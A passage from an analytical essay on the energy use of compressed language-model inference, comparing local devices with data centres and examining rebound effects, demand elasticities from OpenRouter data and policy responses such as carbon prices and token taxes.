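| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.20 | 361 | 113 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.36 | 759 | 57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.48 | 821 | 58 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B, reasoning off | 0.62 | 319 | 170 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B, reasoning on | 0.64 | 2,244 | 171 |

In the paper's headline comparison, Mistral 7B used 8.6 times as much energy per token as the most efficient model. Qwen 2.5 7B used 9 times as much. But smaller models don't always use less energy per answer. With reasoning on, the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model used 2.7 times as much energy per prompt as the 7-billion-parameter one, because its output was much longer.

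Zähl and colleagues had no uncompressed versions to compare, so their results don't show what compression saves. Husom, Goknil and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable LLM Inference for Edge AI*, measured the savings on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. They ran 28 quantized versions of models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters on five benchmarks and measured the whole device's energy use with an external power meter. The 3-bit and 4-bit versions used up to 79 per cent less energy than 16-bit ones. The largest saving is close to the ideal of energy use falling in proportion to the size of the weights, since weights stored in 3.5 bits take up 78 per cent fewer bytes. Some 3-bit models lost a lot of accuracy, especially in mathematics, and the most heavily compressed versions were not always the most efficient.

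Compression can save about as much energy on phones. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, ran Qwen3 4B on an iPhone 16 Pro. Multiplying their power and time figures gives 1,110 joules per query at 16 bits and 350 at 4 bits, a saving of 68 per cent. Accuracy fell from 42.5 to 38.0 per cent. But the 16-bit weights alone would fill the phone's 8 gigabytes of memory, so the uncompressed version may have run unusually badly.

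A device that draws little power can still use a lot of energy if it is slow. Kannan, Firke and colleagues (2026), in *GreenBench*, quote 2.61 joules per token for Qwen 2.5 0.5B on the Raspberry Pi, more than nine times the figure for the gaming card. The Pi's figure covers the whole device, but adding 100 watts for the rest of the desktop would raise the card's figure only to about 0.7 joules. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) reports a similar result for a server, whose ordinary processor drew less power than its graphics chip but used more energy because it took much longer. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and similar devices, used the least energy per trial.

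How fast a computer generates text is also an incomplete guide to its energy use. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* compared three compact desktops running gpt-oss-120b. Each processed a 2,048-token prompt on top of 32,768 tokens of earlier text, then generated 1,024 tokens. Apple's M4 Max generated text faster than NVIDIA's GB10, but the GB10 processed the prompt so much faster that it used less energy overall. AMD's Strix Halo used the most energy of the three.

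### Apple laptops and desktops

Kannan and colleagues claim that a laptop with Apple's M4 Pro chip uses 30 to 40 times less energy per token than data-centre chips, but their measurements don't support this. The chip's measured power peaked at 0.47 watts, only 0.2 watts above idle, while it was supposedly running models with up to 9 billion parameters. They also assumed that the whole laptop drew 10 watts rather than measuring it.

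Some of the reported speeds are also impossible if the laptop reads all the model's weights for each token. The M4 Pro can read 273 gigabytes per second, which limits a 4.7-gigabyte model to 58 tokens per second, but the paper reports 97 on short answers. The claimed advantage is also close to the H100's 400 watts divided by the laptop's assumed power. That calculation ignores how much faster the H100 generates text and how many people it can serve.

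More plausible estimates are around ten times higher than the laptop's. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) measured 15 tokens per second for an 8-bit model with 11 billion parameters on an M2 Pro. At the chip's rated 30 watts, that is 2.0 joules per token, or 2.7 if the whole computer draws about 40 watts. The paper calculates that NVIDIA's L4 would use 2.4 times as much energy as the M2 Pro when handling one request at a time, but notes that the M2 Pro's advantage largely disappears when servers handle many requests at once.

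For larger Macs, Adolf uses peak power figures that Apple published in October 2026. An M3 Ultra running a 27-billion-parameter model in 16 bits used at most 16 joules per token, and the newer M5 Ultra used at most 15. Verma's H100 chip alone used 12.9 joules per token when serving a 32-billion-parameter model to one person. So a good desktop is roughly as efficient as a data-centre chip with a single user, and most of the data centre's advantage comes from sharing each chip among many users.

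Better use of Apple's hardware could reduce the energy used to process prompts, a stage called prefill. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) describes software that uses the M2 Ultra's neural engine, a circuit designed for AI. The software used 0.05 to 0.14 joules per prompt token, while the alternatives used 1.8 to 7.4 times as much. These figures exclude the energy used to generate the answer.

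### The same model at home and in a data centre

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same models on local and data-centre chips. Their main measure, intelligence per watt, is accuracy divided by average power. It is a poor guide to electricity use because it ignores how long a task takes. On a set of command-line tasks, for example, an M4 Max scored 3.7 times higher per watt than a server with eight H100s running the same model, but used 2.9 times as much energy per task. The paper also reports accuracy per joule, which accounts for time.

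When processing one query at a time, NVIDIA's B200 delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max. This gap is uncertain because the results imply that the M4 Max drew about 350 watts, which is higher than other figures suggest. Other results in the paper put the same chip at 170 or 240 watts, and Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* gives a maximum of 145 watts at the wall for a Mac Studio with the older M2 Max. If the M4 Max drew about 145 watts, it would have matched or beaten the B200's accuracy per joule.

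When the B200 handled 64 queries at once, its energy per query for Qwen3 8B fell from 6,449 joules to 548. The reported results for the M4 Max imply about 15,000 joules per query. Correcting the M4 Max's power to 145 watts would lower that to about 6,200 joules, still about 11 times as much as the B200 used when handling 64 queries at once.

We can make a similar comparison for a gaming card, using a 500-token answer from Qwen models of nearly the same size.

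| | Home computer | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen 2.5 7B, 4-bit | Qwen3 8B, 16-bit |
| Chip | RTX 4060 Ti, 1 request | H100, 64 requests |
| Joules per token, chip only | 2.48 | about 0.105 |
| Whole answer, chip only | 1,240 J | 53 J |
| Whole answer, whole system | 1,870 J (0.52 Wh) | 89 J (0.025 Wh) |

The home figure per token comes from Zähl and colleagues. The data-centre figure is Verma's 0.30 joules for the 32-billion-parameter model, reduced by the roughly 65 per cent that the 8-billion-parameter model saved. The last row adds an assumed 60 watts for the rest of the home computer. It also multiplies the data-centre figure by 1.7, Google's ratio, to account for the server, spare machines and building.

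The home computer uses about 21 times as much energy, even though only its model is compressed. If the computer would have been on anyway, we should count only the card's extra power above idle, which gives 1,030 joules, still nearly 12 times the data-centre figure. A larger model in a data centre can also use less energy than the small one at home. Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules per token for Qwen3 32B on a B200 with batches of 512. The gaming card used about 16 times as much per token to run a model less than a quarter of the size.

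The gap in energy use between personal computers and data centres narrows when people share a home or office machine. Knoop and Holtmann measured 0.86 joules per output token on an RTX 5090 running Qwen3 8B in NVFP4 and handling up to eight requests at once.

Ordinary chat uses little energy, whether the model runs on a personal computer or in a data centre. Twenty of these answers a day at home would use about 3.8 kWh a year, while leaving a computer idle at 10 watts all year would use 88 kWh.

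### A small local model instead of a large hosted one

Comparing the same model on a personal computer and in a data centre helps us decide where to run it. But people who replace a hosted chatbot with a local model usually switch to a much smaller one, so to estimate the change in their electricity use, we have to compare the small local model with the large hosted one.

A small model on a personal computer can use less energy per prompt than a hosted chat service. In tests by Zähl and colleagues, the graphics card used 0.10 Wh per prompt to run Llama 3.2 3B, and adding 60 watts for the rest of the computer brings the total to about 0.16 Wh. Published estimates for a hosted chat answer are 0.24 to 0.34 Wh. Qwen 2.5 7B would use about 0.34 Wh, including the rest of the computer, so it would save little or nothing. On the iPhone, Qwen3 4B used 350 joules, or 0.10 Wh, excluding the screen and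 the rest of the phone.

These savings depend on whether the small model can answer the question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 local models on about a million single-turn chat and reasoning queries. For 88.7 per cent of the queries, at least one model could handle the task, but reaching that figure in practice would require knowing in advance which model to use for each query. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, handled 71.3 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent for the best local model of 2023, but it needs far more memory than most laptops have. The smaller Qwen3 8B handled 57.5 per cent and Qwen3 4B 49.6 per cent.

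For chat, a local model passed if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as that of Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model from 2025. A model that passed may still be worse than the best hosted models of late 2026. The researchers removed chat queries that weren't in English.

If a person tries the local model first and turns to a hosted one when it fails, the failed attempt adds to the total. Suppose the local model uses e_L per answer, the hosted one uses e_H, and the local model succeeds with probability p. Trying it first saves energy only if

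e_L + (1 − p)e_H < e_H, or p > e_L / e_H

At 0.16 Wh at home and 0.30 Wh for the hosted answer, the local model has to succeed more than 53 per cent of the time to save energy. The threshold for the phone is 33 per cent. The phone's 4-bit model scored 38 per cent on the researchers' mixed questions, so it would save only about 5 per cent of the energy. Using it only for easy questions would save more.

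Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a system that sent easy queries to small models on M4 Max computers and the rest to Qwen3 235B on a data-centre chip in batches of 16. Sorting the queries with 80 per cent accuracy cut energy use by 64 per cent compared with sending everything to the large model. They attribute the saving mainly to the smaller models, not to better hardware. A hosting company could run the same small models in large batches and probably save even more. The simulation did not include that option, so it is better evidence for using small models than for running them on personal computers.

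A very large model compressed to fit on a home computer can use more energy than a hosted model. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* estimates that very large models in 3 or 4 bits used 5.9 to 10.3 Wh per query on a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1.6 Wh for hosted models. The local models also made more mistakes, so they used 7.8 to 17.3 Wh per correct answer, compared with 1.8 or 1.9 Wh for the hosted models. The paper calculated the local figures from response times and an assumed power draw of 140 watts. The real gap may be wider, because the paper's hosted figure works out at 7.2 joules per token, while Chung and colleagues measured roughly 0.4 joules per token for the chips running Qwen3 235B on long reasoning answers.

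### Buying a computer or keeping an old one

Using a computer that somebody already owns adds no manufacturing emissions, unless the extra work wears it out sooner. Google's figures imply about 0.09 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per chat prompt at the emission rates of local grids, or 3.3 kilograms for twenty prompts a day over five years. Making a desktop computer emits far more than that, so buying one to run those prompts locally would increase total emissions even if it used no electricity.

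The comparison is closer for heavy use of agents. Hausfather's 170 kWh in eight weeks would be about 1,100 kWh a year, or 380 kilograms of emissions at the same grid rate. A new computer could then offset the emissions from its manufacture, but only if it did the same work with much less electricity, which would probably require a much smaller model.

Manufacturers' environmental claims don't always help a buyer do this calculation. Apple's *Mac Studio* specifications list more than 30 per cent recycled content and more than 35 per cent low-carbon electricity in manufacturing, but a buyer can't use those percentages to work out the total emissions from making one machine.

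On personal computers, compression helps most when it delays the purchase of a new machine. Keeping a computer for six years instead of four cuts its manufacturing emissions per year of use by a third, and a 4-bit model may make an older laptop good enough to keep. But compression could also lead the owner to replace a working laptop with a 128-gigabyte machine that can hold a larger model. Nobody appears to have measured which happens more often.

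## The rebound objection: when efficiency raises total energy use

Compression can lower the energy of each answer and still fail to lower the total energy that people spend on AI. The objection to premise 3 runs as follows:

1. Compression makes answers cheaper as well as less energy-intensive.
2. When answers get cheaper, people and companies ask for more of them, or for more elaborate ones.
3. The additional use takes at least as much energy as compression saved.
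4. Compression therefore does not lower total energy use.

Hardly anyone disputes the second step. The conclusion depends on the third, which is much harder to establish. If the additional use offsets only half the energy saved, compression still lowers total energy use.

Many papers on efficient computing never mention rebound. Nylund, Husom and Prillard (2026), in *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS*, searched 160 papers from a workshop on computing within ecological limits, where one would expect rebound to be discussed. About 60 per cent of the papers mention efficiency, but only about 20 per cent also mention rebound.

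### Coal, iron and the forms of rebound

The English economist William Stanley Jevons made the argument in *The Coal Question* (1865), a book about how long Britain's coal would last. Engineers kept finding ways to burn less coal, but Jevons warned that "no one must suppose that coal thus saved is spared", because industry would find other uses for it. In Scotland, the coal needed to make a ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount, and total coal consumption then rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold, although a roughly threefold rise would have been enough to cancel the saving.

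The example is weaker than it looks. Jevons quotes a writer who credits more economical smelting with only part of the growth in the iron trade. The figures don't show how much iron Scotland would have made with the old furnaces.

Jevons also described two mechanisms that matter for AI. Steam ploughs cost about as much to run as horses, so a slightly more efficient engine could bring coal into ploughing, where it had barely been used. A steamship that burned less coal also needed less room to store it, just as compression frees memory as well as saving energy.

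In the 1980s the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes revived the idea, arguing that efficiency improvements that make economic sense for individual users raise energy use across the economy. Harry Saunders named this claim the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate in 1992 and showed that it holds in standard models of economic growth under a wide range of assumptions. This shows that backfire is possible in theory, but not how often it happens.

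Economists measure rebound as the share of the expected saving that fails to appear:

rebound = (1 − actual saving / expected saving) × 100%

If an efficiency improvement is expected to cut energy use by 5 per cent but cuts it by only 2 per cent, the rebound is 60 per cent. If the rebound exceeds 100 per cent, energy use rises, which is called backfire.

Direct rebound comes from greater use of the product that became more efficient, as when cheaper tokens lead a programmer to run more agents. Indirect rebound comes from spending the savings on other things that use energy, as when a company uses the money it saves on AI to pay for business travel. Economy-wide rebound includes both, along with changes in prices, production and growth.

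Most estimates of direct rebound for home heating and cooling in rich countries fall between about 5 and 40 per cent. Rebound can approach 100 per cent in low-income homes, where people had kept rooms cold to save money and heated them more once efficiency improved. The people premise 4 is meant to help are in a similar position, since many have gone without a capable model because of its cost.

Economy-wide estimates are higher and less certain. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* and concluded that rebound may erode more than half of expected energy savings. Santetti (2025) surveys individual results in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*. A simulation of a 5 per cent efficiency gain across the British economy gave a rebound of 30 per cent in the short run and 50 per cent in the long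 run, and a simulation for Spain gave 87 per cent. Estimates for the United States range from 13 to 104 per cent, depending on the method.

Santetti's own estimate of rebound in the United States is close to 100 per cent within about three years. Santetti identifies unexpected falls in energy use that economic activity and energy prices do not explain, treats them as efficiency gains, and tracks how long they last. But a mild winter also lowers energy use for a while, so some of the apparent rebound may be energy use returning to normal.

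Evidence for backfire in particular is thin. A 2009 review by Steve Sorrell, cited in Stern (2020), found that the arguments for backfire were largely rhetorical, anecdotal or based on simple models, and that the evidence could not settle whether it was common. Stern adds that both theory and evidence have advanced since.

Fawcett, in *Identifying the limits of the rebound effect*, is sceptical even of some smaller effects, such as the popular claim that people spend their heating savings on a long-haul flight. By the same logic, Fawcett's own expensive insulation saved twice as much carbon by using up money that could have paid for transatlantic flights as it did by reducing heating. Fawcett adds that efficiency measures often underperform for technical reasons, which can matter more than direct rebound. Likewise, if a 4-bit model saves less than expected because its software is slow or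 its answers are longer, cheaper answers did not cause the shortfall.

### The condition for backfire

Let e be the energy per token and T the number of tokens people use, so that total energy is E = eT. Suppose that the price falls in proportion to e, and that demand has a constant price elasticity h, so T varies as the price to the power −h. Then

E ∝ e × e^(−h) = e^(1−h)

A fall in e lowers total energy when h is below 1 and raises it when h is above 1, where the exponent is negative. The table shows what happens when compression halves the energy per token.

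| Elasticity h | Tokens used | Total energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | 50% lower | 0% |
| 0.5 | 41% more | 29% lower | 41% |
| 1 | 100% more | no change | 100% |
| 1.1 | 114% more | 7% higher | 114% |

Total spending on tokens is price times quantity, so under these assumptions it changes in proportion to total energy. Backfire therefore occurs only if customers spend more on AI in total after the price falls. A company that always spends all of a fixed annual AI budget has an elasticity of 1 and a rebound of exactly 100 per cent.

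A constant elasticity is a convenient simplification. Jevons's example of the steam plough suggests that demand may respond weakly to a falling price until the price is low enough to make a new use worthwhile, and strongly after that.

The assumption about price is the weaker one. A buyer of tokens also pays for chips, buildings, staff and profit, so the price need not move with the energy. If compression reduces energy per token to a fraction r of its old value and the price to a fraction q, total energy changes by a factor of

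r × q^(−h)

and backfire requires h to be greater than ln r / ln q. The table gives four invented cases. The second assumes that electricity is a tenth of the price and that nothing else gets cheaper.

| Energy per token | Price | Total energy, h = 0.5 | Total energy, h = 1.1 | Elasticity needed for backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halves | halves | 29% lower | 7% higher | above 1 |
| halves | falls 5% | 49% lower | 47% lower | above 13.5 |
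| halves | no change | 50% lower | 50% lower | none is enough |
| falls 20% | falls 40% | 3% higher | 40% higher | above 0.44 |

In the second case, backfire is practically impossible, since use would have to double in response to a 5 per cent price cut. The risk is greatest in the fourth case, which can arise when compression frees much chip time or memory but saves little electricity, so that the price falls by more than the energy needed.

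The measurements reported earlier include both kinds. With AWQ at a batch size of 64, Verma's chip used 24 per cent less energy per token but was only 6 per cent faster. If electricity is a tenth of the cost and chip time the rest, the cost per token falls by about 7 per cent. Even with a demand elasticity of 1.1, use would grow by only 8 per cent, and total energy would still be 18 per cent lower.

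In at least five of Chung and colleagues' 13 comparisons with 17 to 64 requests at once, FP8 freed chip time without saving any energy. If a company passed on the lower cost to customers in those cases, total energy use would rise at any elasticity of demand above zero.

Sellers may also keep the saving, as in the third case. Somebody with a fixed monthly subscription already pays nothing extra for another question, so a lower cost to the company affects use only if the company cuts the subscription price, relaxes its limits or adds features. But the retained profit can still raise energy use if the company reinvests it in growth. Sharma (2024), in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*, models cloud companies as systems that turn energy into revenue and reinvest the revenue in growth. The model predicts that a company's annual energy use is proportional to the total revenue it has ever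 earned, and figures from Meta and Google for 2016 to 2022 fit this well.

That fit is weak evidence of rebound. Annual energy use and accumulated revenue were both growing, so some correlation is unsurprising. Sharma also defines efficiency as dollars earned per joule, which rises when a company sells more advertising, even if its computers have not improved.

### How AI users can spend the saving

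People can use more energy on language models without asking them more questions. Between 1920 and 1995, British street lamps became about 20 times more efficient, yet the electricity they used grew thirtyfold. The length of the roads grew by only half, so most of the efficiency gain went into lighting them more brightly.

The AI equivalent is a more capable model, such as a large compressed one that uses more energy per token than the small uncompressed one it replaces. Counting the number of questions users ask would miss this increase.

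Reasoning can use up the saving even faster. With Qwen3 32B, a reasoning answer takes about 23 times as much energy as a chat answer. If compression cut the energy of both by 30 per cent, switching just two of every 100 questions from chat to reasoning would cancel the whole saving.

Agents can generate requests while nobody is at the keyboard, which removes another limit on use. *Towards Green AI* and similar studies measure the energy used for a fixed task, so they cannot show whether people start setting different kinds of tasks.

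*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates this shift. When the price of tokens halves, as it might after a breakthrough in quantization, the simulated companies more than double their token use, partly because they adopt heavier workflows. The paper describes the result as empirical validation of the Jevons paradox, but a simulation only shows what follows from the behaviour its designers assumed.

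Some data centres have a fixed supply of power and more work than they can handle. If compression cuts the energy per token by 20 per cent at a 100-megawatt site, the operator can generate 25 per cent more tokens and still draw 100 megawatts. The rebound at the site is 100 per cent, whatever the price. The effect on total energy depends on what would have happened to the additional requests without compression. There is no saving if nobody would have served them. If the company would have served them from a second site, compression saves the electricity that site would have used, even though the first site's power draw stays the same.

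### Whether the argument carries over to AI

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, give the fullest statement of the objection. They argue that business incentives, regulation and social habits determine what happens to an efficiency gain, so engineers cannot infer an environmental benefit from the gain alone. Their example of direct rebound is that NVIDIA shipped 3.7 million graphics chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the chips had become more efficient. Their examples of indirect rebound are household devices with added AI features and older phones that people replace because the new features do not run on them.

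The economy-wide effect they give as an example could be beneficial. AI companies sign long-term contracts for renewable electricity, which make it less risky to build wind and solar plants that can also supply other customers.

Luccioni and colleagues call it "highly plausible" that efficiency will increase AI's total consumption of resources. This claim is more moderate than their subtitle's reference to Jevons' paradox might suggest, and they acknowledge that the paradox oversimplifies how efficiency, growth and behaviour interact. They also cite Koomey and Masanet, who note that alarming forecasts of computers' electricity use during the dot-com boom did not come true, partly because forecasters overlooked improvements in efficiency.

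Between 2010 and 2018, computing in data centres grew by 550 per cent while their electricity use grew by only about 6 per cent. In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues attribute this partly to efficiency and partly to saturation, since people have only so many hours a day for searching or watching videos. They argue that this pattern might not continue because reasoning models have no such limit, as more computing keeps improving the answers. They name compression and quantization among the efficiency gains that encourage more use, and expect that even a thousandfold improvement in software would go into deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

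This argument doesn't show that people will pay for all the computing that models can use. Wiesner and colleagues themselves describe performance as improving with exponential investment in computing. If each equal step in quality takes ten times as much computing as the last, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes one more step possible for the same money. The step after that would cost ten times as much, and for many everyday questions it won't be worth it.

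People who reply that demand will saturate still have to show that it will do so soon enough. Their argument is fairly convincing for chat, because a person can read only so many answers. It is much less convincing for agents, whose output people may never read in full. Total energy use can also keep growing after the number of users levels off, as people move from chatbots to reasoning and agents.

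Another reply is that AI use would have grown anyway. Suppose compression halves the energy per token in a year when total energy use doubles, so people used four times as many tokens. If they would have used three times as many without compression, total energy use would have tripled, so compression saved a third. If they would have used only one and a half times as many, compression raised the total by a third. Measured energy use doubles in both cases, so that measurement alone can't show whether compression saved energy.

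Both the objection and the reply therefore need an estimate of how much people would have used at the old cost. The chip sales that Luccioni and colleagues cite do not provide one, because sales could have risen for many other reasons. *Position: Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) does not provide one either. It describes the projected growth in data-centre electricity as consistent with a rebound effect, but that growth is equally consistent with strong demand that efficiency has partly offset. The most useful evidence would be elasticities estimated from price changes that were unrelated to shifts in demand.

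Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, propose five tests for claims of sustainability: whether the claim concerns totals or only energy per unit, what it leaves out, what happens to the savings, whether the burden has merely moved elsewhere, and whether any binding rule limits growth. They would require companies that want to expand to prove that total environmental burdens will fall.

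A company can fail that standard even if compression saves a lot of energy compared with what it would otherwise have used. Premise 3 is only the comparative claim. Anyone who advertises compression as making AI sustainable is also making the larger claim, and the tests of Gujral and colleagues are a reasonable way to judge it.

### Whether the extra use is worth it

Additional energy use can benefit people. Brockway and Sorrell (2021), in *Why ‘rebound effects’ may cut energy savings in half*, note that efficiency can improve people's quality of life and make businesses more productive. A family that finally heats its home properly benefits, as does a student who gets a capable tutor for the first time. Even Jevons called the growth that followed from saving coal "gratifying in the present".

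This reply gives up the environmental conclusion and defends compression on other grounds. It succeeds only if the benefits of the additional use outweigh the harm from the additional energy. A person who pays for an answer presumably values it at its price or more, but the price may not include the harm from emissions. The case is also weaker for answers nobody requested, such as automatic summaries above search results, because no user has decided they are worth anything.

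### Policies to accompany efficiency

Economists often answer the rebound objection by recommending a second policy alongside efficiency. A simulation of Austrian households, cited in Santetti's survey, found a rebound of 65 per cent, which a 43 per cent tax on fossil fuel use would neutralise. This reply works only if governments adopt the second policy and make it strong enough.

A carbon price would barely change what AI users pay. Hausfather's eight weeks of heavy agent use caused an estimated 59 kilograms of emissions at the grid rate used earlier. A price of $100 a tonne would add about $6 to the roughly $970 that the tokens would cost at Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices. Few people would run fewer agents because of a 0.6 per cent increase. A carbon price could still lower emissions by making coal and gas power less competitive.

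Wiesner and colleagues also propose caps on the energy available to data centres. If a cap binds, rebound cannot raise total energy use above it, and compression lets people get more answers from the same energy. But a national cap might move the work abroad. Gujral and colleagues propose further limits on water, materials and hardware replacement, and giving scientific and public-interest work priority when capacity is short.

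A tax on tokens would affect use more directly. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose one in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, mainly to replace tax revenue that governments could lose if AI displaces workers. They discuss the Jevons paradox only as part of an objection to the tax, that it would prevent cheap AI from spreading and doing good. They reply that governments could wait to introduce the tax until AI is transforming the economy.

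Whether such a tax would limit rebound depends on its design. Irwin and colleagues describe a tax set as a percentage of the price, for example 10 per cent. This lowers use, but the tax halves when compression halves the price. At an elasticity of 1.1, compression would still raise total energy use by 7 per cent compared with the same tax and no compression. A fixed tax per token, set at 10 per cent of the original price, would not shrink. With the original pre-tax price set at 1, compression would cut the price including tax from 1.10 to 0.60, compared with 0.55 under the percentage tax. Compression would then lower total energy use by about 3 per cent.

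Compression also makes a token tax easier to avoid, because it lets more people and companies run models on their own machines. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a way to tax self-hosted models.

Disclosure rules don't limit use, but they could provide the data needed to measure the rebound. Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* argues for compulsory disclosure because companies' voluntary reports miss much of the impact. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) call for independent checks as well as disclosure, and would require an assessment of environmental harms and social benefits before a company releases a model or builds major infrastructure. To measure the rebound, regulators would need to know companies' total electricity use and how many tokens they generate,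 on which kinds of model and at what price.

The European Union's emissions trading system has capped emissions from power stations since 2005, so extra electricity use by a European data centre should mainly raise the price of permits rather than total emissions. The cap does not cover power stations that supply data centres elsewhere. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive also requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year.

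Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give the documentation to regulators on request but need not publish it. Developers who release models under free and open-source licences are exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

On the form in the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers report the energy used in training, but for inference they report only the amount of computation. Storing weights in 4 bits leaves the number of calculations roughly the same, so that figure would not show whether compression had saved energy. Under the European Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model generally counts as its developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the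 original. Training-free compression takes almost no computation, so people who publish compressed versions normally have no duty to document their energy use.

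## Evidence on whether cheaper inference raises total use

Regulators do not yet collect data on how people respond when tokens get cheaper, but some token sellers publish part of it. If price and energy per token fall together, backfire requires a price elasticity of demand above one. Several researchers have tried to estimate that elasticity, mostly from sales on OpenRouter, which shows prices and token counts side by side. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, put OpenRouter's volume at about 100 trillion tokens a month in May 2026, only roughly 2 per cent of the world's total. They also warn that its customers probably include an unusually large share of developers and sophisticated users.

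### Elasticities from price differences

Demirer and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure how token use responds to price. Their paper uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, but these elasticities come from OpenRouter alone. The researchers collected 32,539 daily observations of how many tokens of each model each hosting company sold, along with the price, the speed and the longest text the model accepted there. They used only open-weight models, because several companies host the same open-weight model at different prices, while a closed model costs nearly the same everywhere.

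They estimated the elasticity in three ways. Comparing all models on the same day, they found that a 1 per cent lower price went with 0.55 per cent more tokens. That figure is too low because better models tend to both cost more and attract more use. Comparing companies that host the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11. Its standard error is 0.22, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5, so even this elasticity may not be above one.

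The elasticity for the whole market is almost certainly lower, because much of the response in these data comes from customers switching. Suppose two companies each sell 100 tokens of the same model, and one cuts its price by 10 per cent. It sells 11 more tokens, an elasticity of about 1.1, but 10 of those go to customers who switched from the other company and only 1 is a token that nobody would have bought before. If both companies had cut their prices, nobody would have had a reason to switch, and total sales would have risen from 200 tokens to about 202, an elasticity of 0.1. An efficiency gain that every host can copy, such as a published compression method, is much closer to the case where both companies cut their prices.

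Some of the measured response to price may also come from OpenRouter's software, which takes price into account when customers let it choose a host for them. Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results count against the Jevons paradox in the short run.

They do not rule it out over longer periods. A company may take a year to decide what to use a model for, and day-to-day price changes would not reveal that decision. Switching makes 1.11 too high for the whole market in the short run, but these slower decisions could make it too low for the long run.

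Lisk (2026) used a different method in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University. Individual models' listed prices hardly ever changed, so Lisk combined the models into 20 groups by developer and price class. The groups' average elasticity was 0.78. For this estimate, Lisk assumed that the whole market was twice the size of OpenRouter's own sales. If the market is one and a half times the size of those sales, the elasticity becomes 1.10.

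Lisk's equation also makes it possible to work out what would happen if every price fell together. Customers would then have no reason to switch between groups, and additional tokens could come only from outside OpenRouter, which by assumption accounts for half the market. With Lisk's price coefficient of 0.211, a 1 per cent cut in every price would raise OpenRouter's total by

(1 − 0.5) × 0.211 ≈ 0.11 per cent

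This estimate illustrates how much a group's elasticity can shrink when switching between models no longer adds to it. It is not a reliable estimate of market-wide demand, because Lisk's method excludes changes that affect all models in the same week, which leaves the result dependent on the assumed market size and the form of the equation.

The lowest estimate comes from OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's use against its price and found that a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. The comparison does not adjust for quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash but had 1.5 times the use. Qwen 2 7B cost about a third as much as Gemini and had roughly a six-thousandth of its use. Such differences between models are very weak evidence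 of how a model's use would change if its own price changed.

Aubakirova and colleagues also see "some evidence" of the Jevons paradox in a group they call efficient giants, which includes Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. When these models became very cheap, developers built them into many products, gave them longer texts and ran them more times per task. This is a plausible account of how rebound happens, but weak evidence of how large it is, since some of the same developers may have moved their work from more expensive models. The researchers state that they do not formally analyse the paradox or its causes.

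Anthropic (2025) compared tasks instead of models, using records of how business customers used Claude through its programming interface. Customers used Claude more often for expensive tasks, probably because they valued that work more. After controlling for the characteristics of the tasks, a 1 per cent higher cost was associated with 0.29 per cent less use. By that estimate, a 10 per cent cost reduction would raise use by about 3 per cent. Anthropic calls the analysis preliminary. It measures how often customers use Claude for a task, so it could miss added use from customers who respond to lower costs by asking for longer answers.

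Economists have studied demand for rented cloud computers for longer than demand for language models. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining that produces useful computation, cites one study that found average elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of machines and another that found about 0.5. Only one category of large customers had an elasticity slightly above one. Cloud computers are used for all kinds of work, so these figures are only a rough guide to demand for language models.

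### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In the summer of 2026, a much larger price change let OpenRouter see how customers respond. OpenAI had released three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July: Sol (the most capable), Terra (mid-range) and Luna (cheap and fast). From 27 July, customers could buy Terra and Luna through OpenRouter at half price. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that three days later, OpenAI cut its own list prices by 20 per cent for Terra and about 80 per cent for Luna. Together, the cuts made Terra 60 per cent and Luna 90 per cent cheaper on OpenRouter until 14 August.

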